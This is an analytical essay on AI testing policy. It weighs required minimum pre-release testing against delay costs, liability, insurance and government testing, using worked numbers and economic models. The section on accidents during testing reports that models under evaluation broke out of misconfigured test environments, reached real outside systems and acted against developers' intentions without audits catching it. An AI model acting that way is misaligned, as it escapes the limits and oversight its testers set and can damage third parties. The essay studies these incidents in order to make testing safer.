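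A year without a disaster is strong evidence against the highest estimates, but it does little to distinguish between the other two columns, which differ eightfold in expected harm. Four more weeks of testing would cost $3.2 million and prevent fifteen-sixteenths of that harm. That is about $19 million in the middle column but only $2.3 million in the left-hand column, which is less than the testing would cost.

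Smaller harms are harder to count. The victim of a computer break-in may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. RAND warns that agents building on one another's attacks could make it even harder to identify who was responsible. Even when investigators identify the model, they would need the developer's test records to tell whether more elicitation would have revealed the ability the attacker used before release.

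## When is more testing worth the delay?

Extra testing is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the value of the money and time it takes. A month's delay is hard to justify for a disaster that would cause $1 billion of damage, but if the damage would be $100 billion, a very small reduction in the disaster's probability is enough to justify the delay.

### The break-even rule

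Let Δp be the amount by which extra testing reduces the probability of a disaster, and H the harm the disaster would do. Extra testing pays when

Δp × H > cost of delay + cost of testing

Assume that a minimum adds the full 28 days of delay, that each day costs $5 million, and that the tests cost $10 million. The total is 28 × $5 million + $10 million = $150 million. These assumptions are unfavourable to testing, because they allow no overlap with other work and a testing cost about three times the earlier budget for one release. The fall in probability needed to break even is $150 million divided by the harm:

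- $1 billion of harm: 15 percentage points
- $100 billion of harm: 0.15 percentage points

Testing can at most reduce the probability of a disaster to zero. If a model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, even perfect tests would prevent only $20 million of expected harm. That would justify the cost of the tests and a two-day delay, but not a month-long delay.

If a developer would pay only a tenth of the $100 billion in harm, testing that costs $150 million must lower the probability of that harm by 1.5 percentage points for the developer to break even. Suppose the testing lowers it by 0.5 points. That prevents $500 million of expected harm, but the developer saves only $50 million and the other $450 million is an externality, so the developer has a financial reason to skip the testing.

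The comparison assumes the developer bears the whole cost of delay. If users bear half, the developer's cost is $80 million and it needs a fall of 0.8 points. The gap is smaller but still more than fivefold.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, the test is instead whether a model's total expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $10 billion of expected benefits and $1 billion of expected harm would pass, even if another $10 million of testing could halve the harm. A break-even rule would require that testing because it compares the benefits and costs of additional testing.

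### Which inputs decide the answer

The table shows how much the probability must fall for the testing to break even, again assuming costs of $5 million a day and $10 million for the tests.

| Added delay | Total cost | $1 billion of harm | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 7 days | $45 million | 4.5 points | 0.45 points | 0.045 points |
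| 28 days | $150 million | 15 points | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |

Whether more testing is worthwhile depends most on the size of the harm, then on the length of the delay. Without a 28-day delay, the testing would need only a fifteenth of the benefit to be justified. The price of the tests matters much less unless the delay is short. With a 28-day delay, doubling that price would raise the total cost by only 7%.

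A developer can work out the added delay from its schedule and the testing cost from its budget. It can also estimate the revenue it loses each day, though users' losses are harder to estimate. But nobody has measured how much extra testing reduces the probability of a disaster. The reduction is the product of at least four other probabilities, with invented values here:

- The model has a dangerous ability that the usual tests miss: 10%.
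- The extra testing finds it: 90%.
- The developer then prevents the harm: 50%.
- The ability would otherwise have led to a disaster: 20%.

Multiplied together, these values give a fall of 0.9 points, six times the fall needed to justify a 28-day delay if a disaster would cost $100 billion. If each value were half as large, the fall would be about 0.06 points, too small to justify the delay. The evidence that more effort raises test scores is relevant mainly to the second value and has little bearing on the fourth.

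In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments need more than rankings of AI risks by likelihood and impact, partly because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive. They note that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. They propose supplementing such rankings by identifying preparations that would help in many different scenarios. Their pilot study is about crisis response, but the same reasoning favours tests that run alongside other work, because these waste little if the model turns out to be harmless.

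The break-even rule is useful even when the probability is unknown, because judging whether it is above 0.15 percentage points is easier than estimating it. The result can depend heavily on rare, very large disasters. Suppose that testing reduces the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1 percentage point and that of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. These reductions are worth $10 million and $100 million. Together they would justify a 14-day delay, which costs $80 million including the tests, but not a 28-day delay. Someone who considers the larger disaster impossible would count only the $10 million, which would not justify even one day of delay.

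### When the last week costs more than it prevents

A testing period can pass the break-even test as a whole even though its last weeks cost more than they save. Suppose again that a model has a 10% chance of a missed ability, that each week of testing halves that chance, and that a missed ability has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would now do $10 billion in harm. Each week costs $35 million in delay and $2.5 million in testing.

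| Week | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $37.5 million | $62.5 million |
| 2 | $50 million | $37.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 3 | $25 million | $37.5 million | −$12.5 million |
| 4 | $12.5 million | $37.5 million | −$25 million |

Four weeks of testing prevents $187.5 million of harm and costs $150 million, for a net benefit of $37.5 million. Two weeks has a net benefit of $75 million. A legislator who checked only that four weeks was worth its cost would miss this, so the right comparison is always with a slightly shorter test. A minimum could reflect this by requiring a short test for every major release and a longer one only when early results show that the model is close to having a dangerous ability.

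### Staged and irreversible releases

A developer can also learn about a model by releasing it to a limited group first. Suppose a dangerous ability shows up in one of every 50,000 ordinary sessions. Ten thousand test runs resembling these sessions would have an 18% chance of revealing it. If the developer gave 1% of its ten million users access and each had one session a day, the ability would appear about twice a day. Somebody would still have to notice it, and the early users may not include anyone who wants to misuse the model.

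A staged release can also reduce the cost of delay. If the users who get early access account for half of the model's value, the daily cost falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. A 28-day test then costs $80 million in total and breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $100 billion harm by 0.08 percentage points.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. But releasing it to a first group of paying customers for their ordinary work would probably still count as deployment.

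Learning from a release is most useful if the developer can reverse it, as Anthropic did when it suspended two hosted models in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes customers' frustration with the suspension, so reversing a release has its own drawbacks. But Anthropic could not have withdrawn the models if it had published their weights.

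In the four-week example, suppose the developer of a hosted model would notice misuse in time to prevent 80% of the harm by switching the model off. The first week of tests then prevents only $20 million of harm, less than it costs, so no added delay is worthwhile. With published weights, the first two weeks still prevent more harm than they cost. Switching a model off does not help against an attack that does all its damage at once, so some testing before release is valuable for hosted models too.

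These differences support a longer minimum for open models. They also support a new test when a developer publishes the weights of a model it previously hosted. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, a change in deployment significant enough to require a risk assessment.

### Accidents during testing

Testing can cause harm. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was deliberately running its models without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. UK AISI separately reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet after its testers intentionally gave it access.

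Reuters reported that Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, paused its own for a shorter time, and resumed both with new safeguards. Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), and OpenAI had already paused part of its training.

A required minimum for elicitation could make such accidents more likely, because it means more runs in which the model has powerful tools and few safeguards. Suppose one run in 100,000 reaches an outside system. Ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks make 1,000 runs, with a 1% chance of at least one accident. A hundred attempts at each task make 10,000 runs and raise the chance to 9.5%. If an accident does $100 million of damage on average, the extra attempts add about $8.5 million to the expected cost, almost as much as the assumed price of the tests.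 If better isolation made escapes a hundred times rarer, the chance would fall to 0.1%, even with 10,000 runs.

The real risk is spread less evenly across runs, because one mistake in a test environment can expose every run in it. An accident may also force a pause, and a three-week pause that held up a release would cost another $105 million at $5 million a day.

The accidents also showed a limit of testing. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions) this severe. Running the same tests for longer might not have revealed it, and Anthropic has since added tests aimed at this behaviour.

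A law that requires more attempts should also require that they take place under secure conditions. For example, the required testing period could start only after someone independent of the testing team had confirmed that the model could not reach outside systems. Without such a condition, part of the harm that the minimum is meant to prevent after release would happen during testing instead.

### Two economic models

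Two economic models formalize a similar trade-off. In both, companies tend to release or adopt new AI too quickly, but neither model includes elicitation effort.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, consider one developer over two periods. In the first, the developer can release an AI system to everyone or to a limited group, which they call beta testing. In the second, it uses what it has learned to decide whether to sell the system to everyone or withdraw it. They assume that

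- each additional user adds to an expected harm that falls on the whole population
- the developer suffers at most the same harm as one household, and is more optimistic than society about how large the harm will be
- a larger test group is more likely to provide useful information, but with diminishing returns.

Suppose each user gains $10 from the system and causes an expected harm of 2 cents to each of 1,000 households. The total expected harm per user is $20, so a wide release would do society more harm than good. But the developer can charge each user up to $10 and suffers at most 2 cents of harm per user itself, so it releases the system.

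When the expected harm is this large, the best policy in the model is to limit the size of the test group and then let a regulator approve or prohibit the wider release. Without regulation, the developer would expose too many people at once. The model therefore supports exposure limits and licensing more directly than it supports a required minimum of testing effort. It also leaves out the fixed costs of testing, so it can't be used to answer the objection that a minimum favours large developers.

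The same economists reached a different conclusion in an earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In that version's model, the developer also chose how novel to make its system, and regulatory approval alone did not stop it from choosing systems that were too risky. Mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best result without requiring approval. The better policy depends on whether a law has to influence what developers build or only how they release it.

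*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly a whole economy should adopt a new technology. The paper assumes that the technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, in which case some sectors will be unable to go back to the old technology. In the model, the harm is proportional to the technology's capability, and people gradually become more confident in the technology as time passes without a disaster.

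In their main example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that use the technology cannot switch back. The harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With annual growth of 2% under the old technology and 2.6% under the new one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If growth under the new technology is 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

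A better technology can justify slower adoption because the possible harm grows with its capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short wait sacrifices a smaller share of them. Companies adopt too early because they count only the harm they would bear themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

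These results depend heavily on how people learn. Under the example's assumptions, 20 years without a disaster reduce the estimated chance of one from 20% to 8.4%, but 28 days reduce it only to 19.94%. A month's delay is therefore almost worthless unless it is used for testing. Acemoglu and Lensman also caution that their inputs are very uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if other measures prevent misuse.

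Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology, so they learn nothing by waiting. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 30% chance it also causes a harm of 4 in each, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Use in the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. If people can then stop using a harmful technology, the second period has an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, and the expected total is a gain of 0.43. If they cannot stop, the expected total is a loss of 0.38.

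Gans therefore favours faster adoption when it is reversible and people can learn only through use. The second condition is less often true when capability tests can reveal some dangers without a public release. The case for delay is strongest when the tests are informative and the release is irreversible, so it is stronger for published weights than for a hosted model.

### Liability, insurance and government testing

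Liability makes the developer pay for the harm its model causes but, unlike an effort minimum, lets it decide how much to test. This is an advantage because the developer usually knows more than a regulator about its model and which tests are worth running. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would also test more than a fixed minimum requires when its model was unusually dangerous.

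But a company cannot pay more than it owns. The table again uses the example of a $100 billion disaster and a 28-day test that costs $150 million.

| Situation | What the developer expects to pay in a disaster | Fall in probability at which it tests |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay for everything, and victims always win | $100 billion | 0.15 points |
| It can pay for everything, but victims can prove only half of cases | $50 billion on average | 0.3 points |
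| It owns $5 billion | $5 billion | 3 points |
| It owns $5 billion and must carry $10 billion of insurance | $15 billion, partly through its premium | 1 point |

For more testing to be worth the delay, a developer with $5 billion needs it to reduce the risk of disaster by twenty times as much as a developer that could pay for all the damage. Liability therefore works worst for small companies with dangerous models, while a required minimum effort works for any company that can afford the tests. Even a large company may have much less to pay with after a disaster, because much of its value depends on investors' confidence in its future.

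Optimism weakens liability too. If a developer believes that the danger is a tenth of what the regulator estimates, it will expect to pay only a tenth of what the regulator expects it to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues find that liability gives the best result only when developers and society agree about the risks. A tax before release could correct for a developer's optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. A developer that had to report its beliefs would have a reason to overstate its worry, because this would lower the tax.

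Compulsory insurance turns a possible future payment into a cost today. If a $10 billion policy has a 1% chance of a claim, its premium must be at least $100 million. Testing that reduced the chance to 0.5% could save the developer $50 million. The insurer would have a reason to demand good tests, and might set its own minimum effort in the contract.

For that to work, insurers would have to estimate a probability that nobody has measured, and they may prefer not to try. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have sought to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. Requiring insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban, and if cover had a low limit, premiums would not reflect most of a very large harm.

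A developer testing its own model may gain from finding nothing. Government-run testing addresses this conflict of interest because a public tester does not profit from the release. The government can also spread the cost of new tests over many models. CAISI and UK AISI already test models that developers submit voluntarily, and Anthropic credits them with materially improving the security of its systems.

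Public testers have their own biases. Like drug regulators, they may pay too little attention to the harm from delay and test for too long. They also need staff and secure systems. UK AISI's accident shows that public testing can go wrong in the same way as private testing.

These policies can support one another. A developer's test records would help victims show that the developer should have found a dangerous ability, and liability would give the developer a reason to keep testing after reaching the minimum. An effort minimum adds most where the other policies are weakest, which is when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets, victims cannot trace the harm to a model, and no insurer or public tester is available.
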